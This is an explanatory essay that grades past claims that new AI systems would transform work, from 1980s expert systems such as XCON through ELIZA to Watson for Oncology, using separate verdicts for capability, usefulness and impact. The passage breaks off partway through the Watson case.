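# The track record of practitioner claims that a new AI release changes everything

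## What counts as a claim of transformation, and how to score one

People who build, sell or work with artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly announced that a new system is about to transform an occupation, an industry or society. They said it of expert systems in the 1980s (programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists). In February 2026, Matt Shumer wrote in *Something big is happening in AI* that AI now did the technical work of Shumer's own job and that other professions, including law and medicine, would go through the same thing within one to five years.

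A *transformation claim* is a public statement that a particular new AI system changes everything. It usually combines three claims that need separate evidence. The *capability claim* is about what the system can do. Shumer, for example, said he described an app in plain English, left the computer for four hours and came back to finished software. The *usefulness claim* is about how much the system helps people in their work. Shumer's is about as strong as possible: "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." The *impact claim* is about what will happen to jobs, firms, security or the economy, and by when. An outsider can check the capability claim in an afternoon by giving the same system similar tasks. Checking usefulness takes longer because it requires comparing people who have the tool with people who don't. Impact claims can mostly be checked only by waiting.

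Readers do judge the parts of such claims separately. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply also titled *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI completes long and complex tasks at record speed but called Shumer's other conclusions irresponsible.

A *practitioner* is someone who builds, sells, deploys or works daily with AI systems, as distinct from a journalist or outside commentator. Shumer, for example, runs an AI company, OthersideAI, and invests in the field. Practitioners are worth listening to because they get new systems earlier and use them more intensively than anyone else. Many of them also gain when other people believe them, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't make those claims false.

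A *release* is the moment when a developer makes a new or updated system available to people outside the company. On February 5, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Shumer's essay appeared in *Fortune* six days later.

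### The systems, and where they stand in December 2026

Most recent claims concern *language models*, programs trained on huge quantities of text to answer questions and write prose and computer code. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser, takes in the result, and repeats until it judges that the goal is met. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

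A *capability jump* is a release after which systems reliably do things that earlier ones could not, as shown by tests that the makers do not control. A new benchmark record is not enough. Sarma and colleagues report that four developers released major models between November 17 and December 11, 2025, and that each model briefly held top positions on benchmarks before the next one overtook it. Counting every record as a jump would give four jumps in 25 days. Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Many leading ones saturate within two years (the best systems score too near the top for the test to separate them), and test questions get into the training text.

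The word "reliably" matters too. A common measure for agents is the *time horizon*, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. In December 2025 the evaluation group METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours for a 50% success rate. That was above the existing exponential trend, but the model still failed about half the tasks of that length.

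That figure is now a year old, and progress has sped up since. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is advancing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. (METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.) Assuming nobody deliberately slows progress much, the update's forecasters now all think that automated researchers will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would prefer them alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. So when a program from the 1980s or from 2023 fell short of its billing, that is evidence about how well practitioners judged the systems of their day, but almost no evidence about what AI can't do now.

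### Right about capability, wrong about impact

An AI system can work as claimed and still change very little for years. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then it is deployed in widely used products, and then it has measurable effects on things like productivity and the labour market. A practitioner who has seen the first stage has direct knowledge of that stage only. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar division into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review of their work at Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, applies these terms to law: building the next language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

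Tests of the model can mislead about the later steps. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that although AI can pass the bar exam, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a gap between capability and reliability. If a system drafts a good contract nine times in ten, someone still has to check every draft.

People disagree about how long the later steps take. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite this history but warn against relying on it, since software spreads over the internet almost at once and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They also note that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Shumer's essay also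 says that the capability for massive disruption could exist by the end of 2026 but would then take some time to work through the economy.

Predictions can also be too low. In December 2024, a forecaster who writes at Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, registered predictions for the end of 2025. They were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI revenue.

A claim's score can depend on which part of it is graded. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed, citing a rise in the number of American radiologists from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That is a fair verdict on the advice and its implied impact. But the prediction about deep learning was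 a capability claim, and the number of radiologists doesn't show whether software in 2021 read scans better than radiologists did.

### Four verdicts

Each part of a claim therefore gets its own verdict, and there are four.

*True on time* means that the claim came true by the date the speaker gave or implied. For example, AI Forecast Ledger credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with forecasting that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That year, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, which met the gold-medal standard.

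*Right but early* means that the claim came true well after that date. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field that publishes forecasts and grades them itself, predicted in 2023 that some group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. It graded this a miss a year later, but the prediction has since come true. It treats such cases as plain misses because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." That rule has merit, since a student who gave up radiology in 2016 would get little comfort from hearing decades later that the warning had been early. A separate verdict is still useful because misjudging the speed of a change is a different mistake from misjudging its direction, and the State of AI Report finds that its own misses have more to do with timing than direction.

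Almost any claim about an improving technology can end up "right but early" if one waits long enough. Fisher (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, lists the proper time frame for a prediction among the basic questions that divide believers in AI's transformative effects from sceptics, so there is no neutral cut-off. The best remedy is probably to state how long the delay was. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, did this for a detailed scenario they had helped write, and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, a change predicted to take twelve months takes about eighteen.

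*Not borne out* means the date has passed and the content has not come true. If it comes true later, the verdict changes to "right but early".

*Too vague to score* covers claims that no outcome could contradict. Shumer's essay has several, including that the next two to five years will be "disorienting" and that no work done on a computer is safe "in the medium term". It also repeats a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which can eventually be scored because it has a quantity and a deadline. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that they made *AI 2027*, the scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded, as concrete and quantitative as they could because most claims about the future are vague.

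A claim whose date lies ahead gets no verdict yet. The outer limit of Shumer's one to five years is February 2031.

### False alarms and missed jumps

Practitioners can misjudge a release in two ways. A *false alarm* is a release they call transformative that turns out not to be. A *missed jump* is a real capability jump that they dismissed or failed to predict. Someone can avoid either error entirely by giving every release the same verdict, so neither count means much alone.

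Suppose developers put out ten releases, two of which are real jumps, and practitioners hail eight as transformative, including both jumps.

| Invented example | Real jump | No jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hailed | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Not hailed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The practitioners recognised every jump, but only two of the eight releases they praised were jumps. A release they praise therefore has a 25% chance of being a jump. The *base rate*, the share of jumps among all releases, is two in ten, or 20%, so hearing the praise raises the estimate by five percentage points.

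Praise adds so little because practitioners praise most releases. They praise 100% of the real jumps and 75% of the other releases, so praise is only 1.33 times as likely for a jump as for a non-jump. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 1.33 gives 1 to 3, which is again a 25% chance. If they had praised only three releases, the two jumps and one other, their praise would have raised the chance of a jump from 20% to 67%. In the original example, their silence is stronger evidence than their praise, since neither of the two releases they passed over was a jump, though two cases is very few.

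A sceptic who dismissed all ten releases would be right eight times, compared with four for the practitioners, but would have missed both of the events that mattered and would have said the same thing whatever came out. Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley reported that 96.6% of his forecasts of tornado or no tornado were correct. A critic, Gilbert, replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored above 98%.

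One fairer score takes the share of real events that a forecaster announced and subtracts the share of non-events that they also announced. Someone who always says yes or always says no gets zero, and a perfect forecaster gets 100%. The invented practitioners get 100 minus 75, or 25%, and the sceptic gets zero. *Finley Tornados*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives Finley 52%, so he did have some skill, although Gilbert was right about the arithmetic.

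Whether a false alarm or a missed jump in capability is worse depends on who will act on the claim. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should respond to new capabilities, since a dangerous one can do harm before many people use it, while labour and education policy can wait for visible economic effects. A security agency might reasonably accept six false alarms to catch two jumps, but a hospital deciding how many radiologists to train probably should not.

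### Gaps in the record

Filling in that table for the real history of AI would require a list of every notable release and what practitioners said about each, and nobody has one. The surviving evidence is mostly from the top row, and it covers only the spectacular failures and the successes that people like to retell. People don't tell stories about a release that drew ordinary praise and proved moderately useful. Dismissals are even harder to find, because people seldom put on record that they tried something and were unimpressed.

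The success rate can depend heavily on which claims are counted. AI Forecast Ledger logs "the loudest" public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven and counted one as a hit, or 20%. State of AI Report grades every forecast it has published. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which gives a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. The comparison is rough because State of AI Report grades its own forecasts, and many of them concern acquisitions, chips or policy rather than the effects of a new system. Neither percentage estimates how often practitioners are right about new releases.

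Recent claims are also hard to score because little time has passed. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions of a widely read 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027. After two years, it rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The "on track" ratings are judgements about trends, which can change.

Waiting for deadlines also skews which claims get settled first. A prediction for 2031 can come true any day before then, but it can't fail until the deadline passes. The failures recorded so far therefore come from the claims with the shortest deadlines, which tend to be the boldest. All four misses in the ledger had target dates of 2025 or earlier.

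## Expert systems: what became of the programs sold in the 1980s

Every deadline that practitioners set for expert systems in the 1980s has passed, so anyone can now check those claims in full. The evidence isn't limited to famous cases, because a researcher followed up on a 1987 list of commercial systems to find out which ones people still used five years later.

An expert system has two main parts. The *knowledge base* holds facts about a narrow subject and rules for using them. The *inference engine* is a general program that applies those rules to a particular case. Ordinary software mixed the two together, so changing the knowledge meant rewriting the procedure. With an expert system, at least in theory, someone could just add a rule.

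The Computer History Museum has preserved a rule from a program that diagnosed faults in industrial cookers. Shortened and split into two steps, it reads:

- IF the temperature at the cooling spray is wrong, and the air signals into and out of its controller are correct, and its valve is not open, THEN the valve is faulty.
- IF the valve is faulty, THEN tell the operator to check the instrumentation and the air signal.

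Suppose an operator reports a wrong temperature, correct air signals and a closed valve. The engine stores these three facts and compares them with every rule. All the conditions of the first rule hold, so the engine adds a fourth fact, that the valve is faulty. On the next pass, this satisfies the second rule's condition, and the engine prints the advice. If the valve had been open, neither rule would have applied, and the operator would have got no advice unless someone had written another rule for that case.

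The rules come from interviews with specialists, a procedure that *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes. A *knowledge engineer* collects five to ten test cases and watches a specialist solve them, which reveals more than asking for a description. The engineer writes down the steps and tries to solve a case by following the notes exactly, while the specialist points out what is missing. Other specialists then work through the same cases, in case the first has an unusual way of working. The builders of the Dipmeter Advisor, an oil-exploration system, discovered late in the project that their specialist did. This process takes time. For Pride, a system that helped engineers design the paper path in photocopiers, the team wrote more than 20 closely typed pages and over 100 pages of appendices before writing any code.

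### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, let customers pick the individual parts of its VAX-11/780 computer. A typical system had about 90 components, and some orders lacked an essential part or included incompatible parts. DEC's technical editors had to catch these problems by hand. Three attempts to automate the job had failed before John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took it on in December 1978. McDermott called his program R1, and DEC called it XCON.

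The prototype had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* that its mistakes on harder orders suggested it had about half the knowledge it needed. That estimate was too optimistic, as the program had about 750 rules five months later and, according to Bobrow and colleagues, about 3,500 by 1986.

DEC tested the program in October and November 1979 on its 50 most recent orders. Six specialists checked the results, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found twelve mistakes, ten of them in details finer than the human configurers normally worked out. If each mistake was in a different order, the program got 38 of the 50 right, or 76%, just above the 75% McDermott had committed to. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, reports that the program then configured over 500 orders between January and June 1980,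 applying about a thousand rules to a typical order in two and a half minutes of computer time.

Later figures are more impressive. By 1986, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. That estimate is consistent with Bobrow and colleagues, who had heard that XCON repaid its development cost every few months. They put the work after the prototype at more than 50 person-years. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, 50 person-years would cost $5 million, which the estimated savings would cover in about ten weeks. But both figures probably come from DEC, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

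By the standards of the time, the capability claim for XCON was true, and the usefulness claim probably was too. But the success depended partly on luck. DEC nearly cancelled the project three times. McDermott also almost started with the older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components, and he thought that if he had, DEC would probably never have adopted the program.

### Promises and market forecasts

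Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped found the field and two companies that sold its products, generalised from cases like this one. In 1988 he published *The Rise of the Expert Company* with Pamela McCorduck and Penny Nii, subtitled "How Visionary Companies Are Using Computers to Make Huge Profits". According to the review *The rise of the expert company (4)*, the jacket called the book a "road map to the future of business", and the authors believed that companies and nations that automated their expertise would gain a significant advantage over competitors. The Los Angeles Times (1988) accepted that AI was "dramatically changing" how some major American corporations worked.

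Reviewers who knew the technology disagreed about the book *The Rise of the Expert Company*. *The rise of the expert company (1)*, a favourable review, welcomed its dozens of examples of systems that paid their way. *The rise of the expert company (2)* called the book "disappointing stuff" and ended by asking why such a high proportion of systems remained demonstrators rather than working tools. The dozens of successes are good evidence that expert systems could pay, but they don't help a manager estimate the chance that the next one will, because the book's authors went looking for successes.

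Market researchers made claims that are easier to check. Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987) collected forecasts from several firms, all of which expected rapid growth. European spending was forecast to grow five- to tenfold by 1992. The same firms' estimates of American spending in 1986 ranged from $400 million to $1 billion, so a forecast that missed by a factor of two would prove little. But Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995) reports that one predicted market of $4 billion turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller, or roughly $400 million. Differing definitions could account for some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

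The forecasts may have been wrong partly because forecasters relied on vendors. For its report on the AI market, the market research firm INPUT (1985) interviewed vendors and supplemented the interviews with periodicals, newspapers and government reports. Vendors know their own sales plans well, but they may know much less about whether customers still use what they bought the year before.

One trade newsletter graded its own forecasts. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimated sales of the software packages companies used to build expert systems. The mid-sized packages ran on personal computers and workstations and mostly cost $5,000 to $8,000.

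| American sales | Estimate for 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Estimate for 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized packages | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| Mainframe packages | 175 | 400 | 237 |
| Revenue from mainframe packages | $11 million | $25 million | $22 million |

The newsletter called its own method "less than scientific". Its forecast for mid-sized packages missed partly because its original 1988 figure accidentally included some European sales. The forecasters correctly predicted growth but badly overestimated its speed. Unit sales grew by about 30% in one category and 35% in the other, and mainframe revenue doubled.

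### Warnings from inside the field

Some AI researchers had expected disappointment. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Roger Schank and Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built XCON) took part in a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. McDermott described a worst-case scenario, not a forecast, in which five years later the start-ups had failed, big companies had lost interest and nobody could get money for AI. The scenario was too bleak about the customers, but it described the vendors' troubles of the late 1980s fairly well.

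Two years later, Bobrow and colleagues wrote that vendors sometimes overstated the power of their tools and understated the work needed to solve real problems. They noted that one vendor, Teknowledge, used to end its presentations with a slide saying that knowledge engineering was more than software engineering, and had recently added the line "(But not much more.)" They also described projects that ended abruptly once the excitement of the prototype had faded and someone had worked out what maintenance would cost. Their rule of thumb was that a suitable task takes a specialist an hour or two. Tasks of a few minutes probably aren't worth the effort, and longer ones usually need too much knowledge. They considered any task that depended on common sense or on understanding English a poor candidate.

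These authors called XCON a real success and built expert systems themselves, so they were not sceptics about the technology. DEC's own staff took a similar position. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit wrote that AI was changing how DEC did business, but ended with a caution against inflated expectations. People who built or maintained these systems seem to have been able to stay enthusiastic while learning which parts took the most work.

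### One adviser, two forecasts

The Butler Cox Foundation, a research service that a British consultancy ran for its member companies, reported on expert systems twice in four years. The two reports are useful to compare because Charles Chang worked on both, and the adviser and the audience stayed much the same.

The first report, *Expert Systems* (Chang, Melamud and Seabrook, 1983), predicted that the systems would "not revolutionise data processing during the next five years". Of the 41 systems it listed, only XCON had had a genuine commercial impact. It said that a typical system might cost a million dollars or more to develop, and that a large knowledge base would be as difficult to maintain as to build. Several things had to improve, including methods of acquiring knowledge and the supply of skilled people, but the only improvement the report considered certain was cheaper hardware.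 It advised most members to restrict themselves to cases that met a demanding list of conditions, including a user able to maintain the knowledge base.

The October 1987 report concluded instead that expert systems were ready for exploitation and that there would be a "limited window of opportunity" to gain an advantage over competitors. It compared their importance to that of disc files and personal computers. The Butler Cox Foundation (1987) was more restrained in the management summary, acknowledging that there were still only a few successful large-scale applications, alongside many small ones that gave genuine benefits.

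Expert system *shells*, packages with a ready-made inference engine and an empty knowledge base, had become available for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Earlier tools cost tens of thousands and needed special hardware that cost about as much again. More companies were also trying the technology. Of 104 members who answered a questionnaire, 13% had expert systems in operation and another 62% had them in pilot, experiment or development. Suppliers claimed 4,400 applications, though two suppliers accounted for 3,500 of those.

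The 1983 forecast was *true on time*. It was right about details as well as about the lack of dramatic change, which is easy to predict correctly. Hardware got cheaper. Four years later, most of the members who responded were still experimenting, and the foundation still listed better ways of acquiring knowledge among future developments.

The 1987 report claimed that the technology worked in practice, which was *true on time*. Buchanan (1986), in *Expert systems*, had already listed about sixty systems in field tests or routine use, and Butler Cox examined or heard of more than 200 practical applications. The report's claim about a window of opportunity is *too vague to score* because it gave no date or measure of success. The report also passed on market forecasts for 1992, which Gill's evidence suggests were *not borne out*.

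Butler Cox was wary of sales claims. In its second report, it complained of "an excess of marketing hype" and warned that many so-called consultants had hardware or software to sell. It also cited a *New Scientist* article of December 1986, "Expert systems: the bubble bursts", in which an American supplier predicted an "AI winter", a period in which money and interest drain out of the field. Butler Cox more likely went wrong by treating a fall in the cost of getting started as a fall in the total cost. A cheap shell does not reduce the months of interviews or the years of upkeep, and the 1983 report had identified upkeep as one of the hard parts.

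### The systems of 1987, five years later

Gill used a telephone survey to locate an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue, and gathered detailed information on each one. Between 1987 and 1992, companies abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse. About a third continued to thrive.

The catalogue listed the systems before anyone knew how they would turn out, so the study avoids the bias of a collection of success stories. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* searched publications and found records of 440 expert systems in use. Companies are more likely to publish when they have just built a working system than when they stop using one. The 440 records are therefore evidence that many systems reached operation, but Gill's figure of one third is better evidence of how long systems lasted.

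A survival rate of a third over five years is equivalent to losing about 20% of the remaining systems each year. It is hard to say whether that was unusual, because a survey of expert systems alone can't show how many ordinary business programs from 1987 lasted the same five years. Some of those programs would also have been abandoned as companies merged, changed products or replaced their computers.

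Gill's main finding was that missed technical or economic objectives did not explain why many systems were short-lived. The most important reasons were managerial: users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities shifted.

Bobrow and colleagues describe a similar case at Xerox. DARN was a prototype for diagnosing faults in a computer's disk unit, a job that took up 30–50% of the repair group's resources. After three months of work, the project paused for another three. By the time it resumed, the company had replaced the disk unit with one that had a single circuit board. Technicians could just swap out the board, so they no longer needed DARN's rules, although nothing was wrong with them.

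Gill (1996), in *Expert Systems Usage*, looked further into user acceptance and found that long-term use was related to how a system changed its users' tasks, as research on job design would predict. XCON roughly fits this pattern. It took over the repetitive part of the technical editors' work, and Bobrow and colleagues report that the editors were more satisfied with the work that remained.

A rival explanation blames the technology. Expert systems were *brittle*, meaning that they failed abruptly on cases their rules didn't cover, and they needed constant and expensive upkeep as the world changed. XCON is the best test of this, because its builders recorded what the upkeep consisted of. Bobrow and colleagues break down roughly 2,500 rules that DEC added to the original system:

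| Purpose of the added rules | Share |
|---|---|
| Major refinements of existing knowledge | Just under 40% |
| Minor refinements to improve output | 10% |
| New types of computer | About 35% |
| Wider task, such as laying out cables | About 15% |

About half the new rules therefore corrected or refined what the program already did. About another third were needed because DEC brought out new computers, and only the remaining 15% went toward a more ambitious program. This is strong evidence that the program needed a lot of maintenance, and Middlesex University adds that DEC later had to pay for expensive rewriting to keep it working. Finding people to maintain it was also hard. Polit says that DEC's own group took about a year to take over maintenance, with much help from Carnegie Mellon. DEC later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train more people.

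These facts also show that the two explanations overlap. When a company loses the one person who understands 1,000 interacting rules and then stops using the system, a survey can correctly record "inability to retain developers", and an engineer can correctly blame a design that only a few people could maintain. Gill's finding rules out the simplest technical explanation, that the programs never worked or were never worth the money. But the technology could still be at fault, since a system that meets its targets in its first year can be too expensive to maintain by its fourth. The most plausible reading is that high maintenance costs made expert systems unusually dependent on good management. DEC tolerated the expense because XCON was so valuable to it, but few applications were that valuable.

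Follow-up surveys have other weaknesses. They rely on what people remember and are willing to admit, and someone who championed an abandoned system may prefer to blame a reorganisation. They also give a small advisory program the same weight as XCON, which may have been worth more than dozens of the other systems combined. A program that repaid its cost within months was a good investment even if it was switched off three years later. Gill's third therefore measures how many systems stayed in use, and the share worth building could have been considerably higher.

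Other surveys suggest that the surviving programs mostly did modest work. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in a survey that began under Britain's government-backed Alvey programme, found that operational projects were relatively simple in form and scope. They thought this might be a strength, because it could correct executives' misconceptions. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a later survey of British organisations, found very little use of the technology, and that use was often in routine roles.

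In *Tiger in a Cage*, Feigenbaum (1993) still claimed that expert systems sped up professional work by factors of ten to several hundred, but he conceded that general adoption had been "cautious, slow" and that growth had been linear rather than exponential. He did not know why, and asked whether the technology had some fundamental flaw that the best examples concealed. Five years after *The Rise of the Expert Company*, its lead author still maintained that the systems were useful but no longer defended the book's claim about the pace of their impact.

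### Lisp machines, the Fifth Generation and the AI winter

The most visible failures were among the suppliers. Many American expert systems used the programming language Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers, so companies such as Symbolics sold *Lisp machines*, workstations built to run it fast. In 1986 even careful observers thought this approach was sensible. DEC had rebuilt XCON's underlying software in a faster language for daily use, and Bobrow and colleagues thought the new, cheaper Lisp machines might have made such rebuilding unnecessary.

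By 1987 Butler Cox had evidence that software for specialised hardware was selling below expectations, while tools for microcomputers sold extremely well. Cutter Information Corp. reports that several tool vendors went out of business in 1987 and 1988, and that the Lisp vendors realised how few companies wanted their products. Lisp workstations still made up an estimated 20% of the hardware in use for expert systems, but companies had bought most of them before 1989. VP-Expert, a $249 package for personal computers, had sold about 60,000 copies, many of them to schools.

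The collapse of the Lisp machine market is weaker evidence against expert systems than it looks, because much of the demand had moved to ordinary computers. Cutter Information Corp. thought the market entered 1990 in its best shape for three years, with several hundred substantial applications and several thousand smaller ones in use, and expected 1991 and 1992 to be better still. Gill's results suggest that this was too optimistic, at least about the older systems. Vendors and their investors did go through an AI winter, but their customers' experience was more mixed.

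Governments had also invested in expert systems. At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a plan for a new kind of computer that would rely heavily on them. Chang and colleagues described it as a widely publicised plan to overtake IBM as the world's leading computer force, and thought that its systems might emerge in perhaps ten years. Other countries responded with their own programmes, and by 1987 Butler Cox put investment in expert systems and related AI at several billion dollars in Europe alone. The Japanese project did build working parallel computers for logical reasoning, but there was almost no commercial market for them, partly because ordinary processors had improved so quickly, and Japan did not overtake IBM with them. The impact claim was *not borne out*, but other governments had spent money in response to it before anyone could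 judge whether it was right.

### Business rules

Some of the technology survived under a less ambitious name, *business rules* software. Banks and insurers still have thousands of explicit rules about who qualifies for a loan or what a policy covers. The software keeps these rules separate from the rest of a program, much as an expert system did, so staff can change a lending limit without rewriting the application. Neuron Data, one of the tool vendors in the 1990 newsletter, later became Blaze Software and sold rule engines for this purpose.

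The narrow claim that companies would find it useful to store specialists' rules separately has therefore held up. That is weak evidence that the larger claim was right but early. Feigenbaum and his co-authors promised decisive advantages to companies that automated their expertise, whereas business rules mostly automate policies that a company has already written down. That is much easier, because nobody has to extract the knowledge from a specialist. The mechanism has changed less than the claims made for it. The open-source rule engine Drools grew out of Rete, an algorithm for matching facts to rules that Charles Forgy developed at Carnegie Mellon for the same family of languages in which McDermott wrote XCON.

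## Conversational systems from ELIZA to ChatGPT

Most expert systems answered narrow questions for a narrow range of users. Other programs let anyone type or speak in ordinary language, and claims about four of them are now old enough to check: ELIZA in 1966, IBM's Watson after 2011, the messaging bots of 2016 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

Nobody has followed up a list of old chatbots as Gill did with the expert systems of 1987, so the evidence here consists of case histories. A case history can show how a particular system failed or lasted, because it covers the steps between the launch and the outcome. Four famous launches can't give a success rate, but comparing them can rule out explanations. For example, all four offered conversation with a machine, so conversation alone can't explain why only ChatGPT kept a mass audience.

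### ELIZA and the computer therapist

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. The program looks for a keyword in the user's sentence, splits the sentence with a template linked to that keyword, and rearranges the pieces into a reply (Weizenbaum, 1966). For example, one template splits "It seems that you hate me" into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule drops the first piece and puts the third into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". Any other verb would have worked too, because the program ignores the meaning of the third piece. When it finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

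ELIZA's best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who reflects patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist is one of the few people who can seem to know almost nothing about the world without worrying the patient. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking.

Weizenbaum did not claim that ELIZA would change everything. In his 1966 paper, he set out to explain the program so plainly that readers would stop being impressed by it. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that the DOCTOR script was only an example meant to demonstrate a platform, and that Weizenbaum never thought the program was intelligent.

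The claim came from the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, whose group was building a similar program for actual patients. *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) proposed the program for hospitals that were short of therapists. Colby's group wrote that it could handle "several hundred patients an hour" because many people could share one computer. They gave no date, and the proposal had several conditions, which Weizenbaum quoted in a later attack on the idea, reprinted in *Computers and People* (1976): the program needed more work before clinical use, the method still had to prove beneficial, and a human therapist would help design and run the system.

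Selmi, Klein and colleagues (1982) report in *An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression* that nobody ever tested ELIZA in a clinic. Almost all users of Colby's programs, they write, felt annoyed or frustrated because the computer often failed to answer pertinent questions. Their source for these reactions is Colby's own five-page paper from 1966, which also contains the hope of treating hundreds of patients an hour.

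People's reactions to DOCTOR made it easy to expect more of it. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When Weizenbaum suggested recording overnight conversations, users objected that this would be spying on their most intimate thoughts. These stories are good evidence that a very simple program can absorb people. Some of the psychiatrists who saw DOCTOR seem to have confused this with the ability to help a depressed person, for which the stories provide no evidence.

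The claims about the capability and usefulness of the 1960s programs were *not borne out*. The impact claim had no deadline, which strictly makes it *too vague to score*, but something like it has since happened. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The survey covered 1,009 people in November 2025 (HealthDay, 2026). Judged only by the number of users, Colby's group was *right but early* by roughly six decades.

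But Colby's group also made the idea conditional on the treatment working, and heavy use doesn't show that it works. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that in a June 2026 survey, 36% of American adults said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, and 17% said they do more to help. The survey measured opinion, not patients' health. The setting has also changed, since Colby's group proposed a hospital treatment supervised by a therapist, whereas most of the young people in RAND's survey had told nobody about their chatbot use.

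Selmi and colleagues responded to the earlier failure by attempting much less. They thought computers were unlikely to deliver psychotherapy in its existing form, so they wrote a program called MORTON that taught one well-defined treatment for mild to moderate depression over six to eight sessions, mainly through multiple-choice questions. Colby had made his larger claim without a controlled test, but they planned to test whether MORTON was useful by randomly assigning volunteers to the program, a human therapist or a control group.

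### Watson and cancer

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two former champions at the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The system searched a large store of text for possible answers and scored the evidence for each. IBM then used the Watson name for medical products. The best known, Watson for Oncology, recommended cancer treatments.

Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, found that Watson's treatment recommendations were based entirely on training by a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The doctors told the system which treatments they preferred for patients with particular characteristics, then reinforced this with real cases. The training took no account of whether the patients in those cases had lived or died. The software searched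 the medical literature only for background reading to accompany a recommendation.

Watson for Oncology had a lot in common with the expert systems of the 1980s, including the need for manual updates. IBM and the hospital took nearly six years to cover seven types of cancer. When a conference presentation changed the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week, the trainers had to add new literature and cases before the software reflected the change.

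According to Fierce Biotech, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston signed up IBM's Watson in October 2013 for its "mission to eradicate cancer". An IBM sales representative said Watson for Oncology could even identify "new approaches" to treatment. IBM saw health care as a $200 billion market over the following several years.

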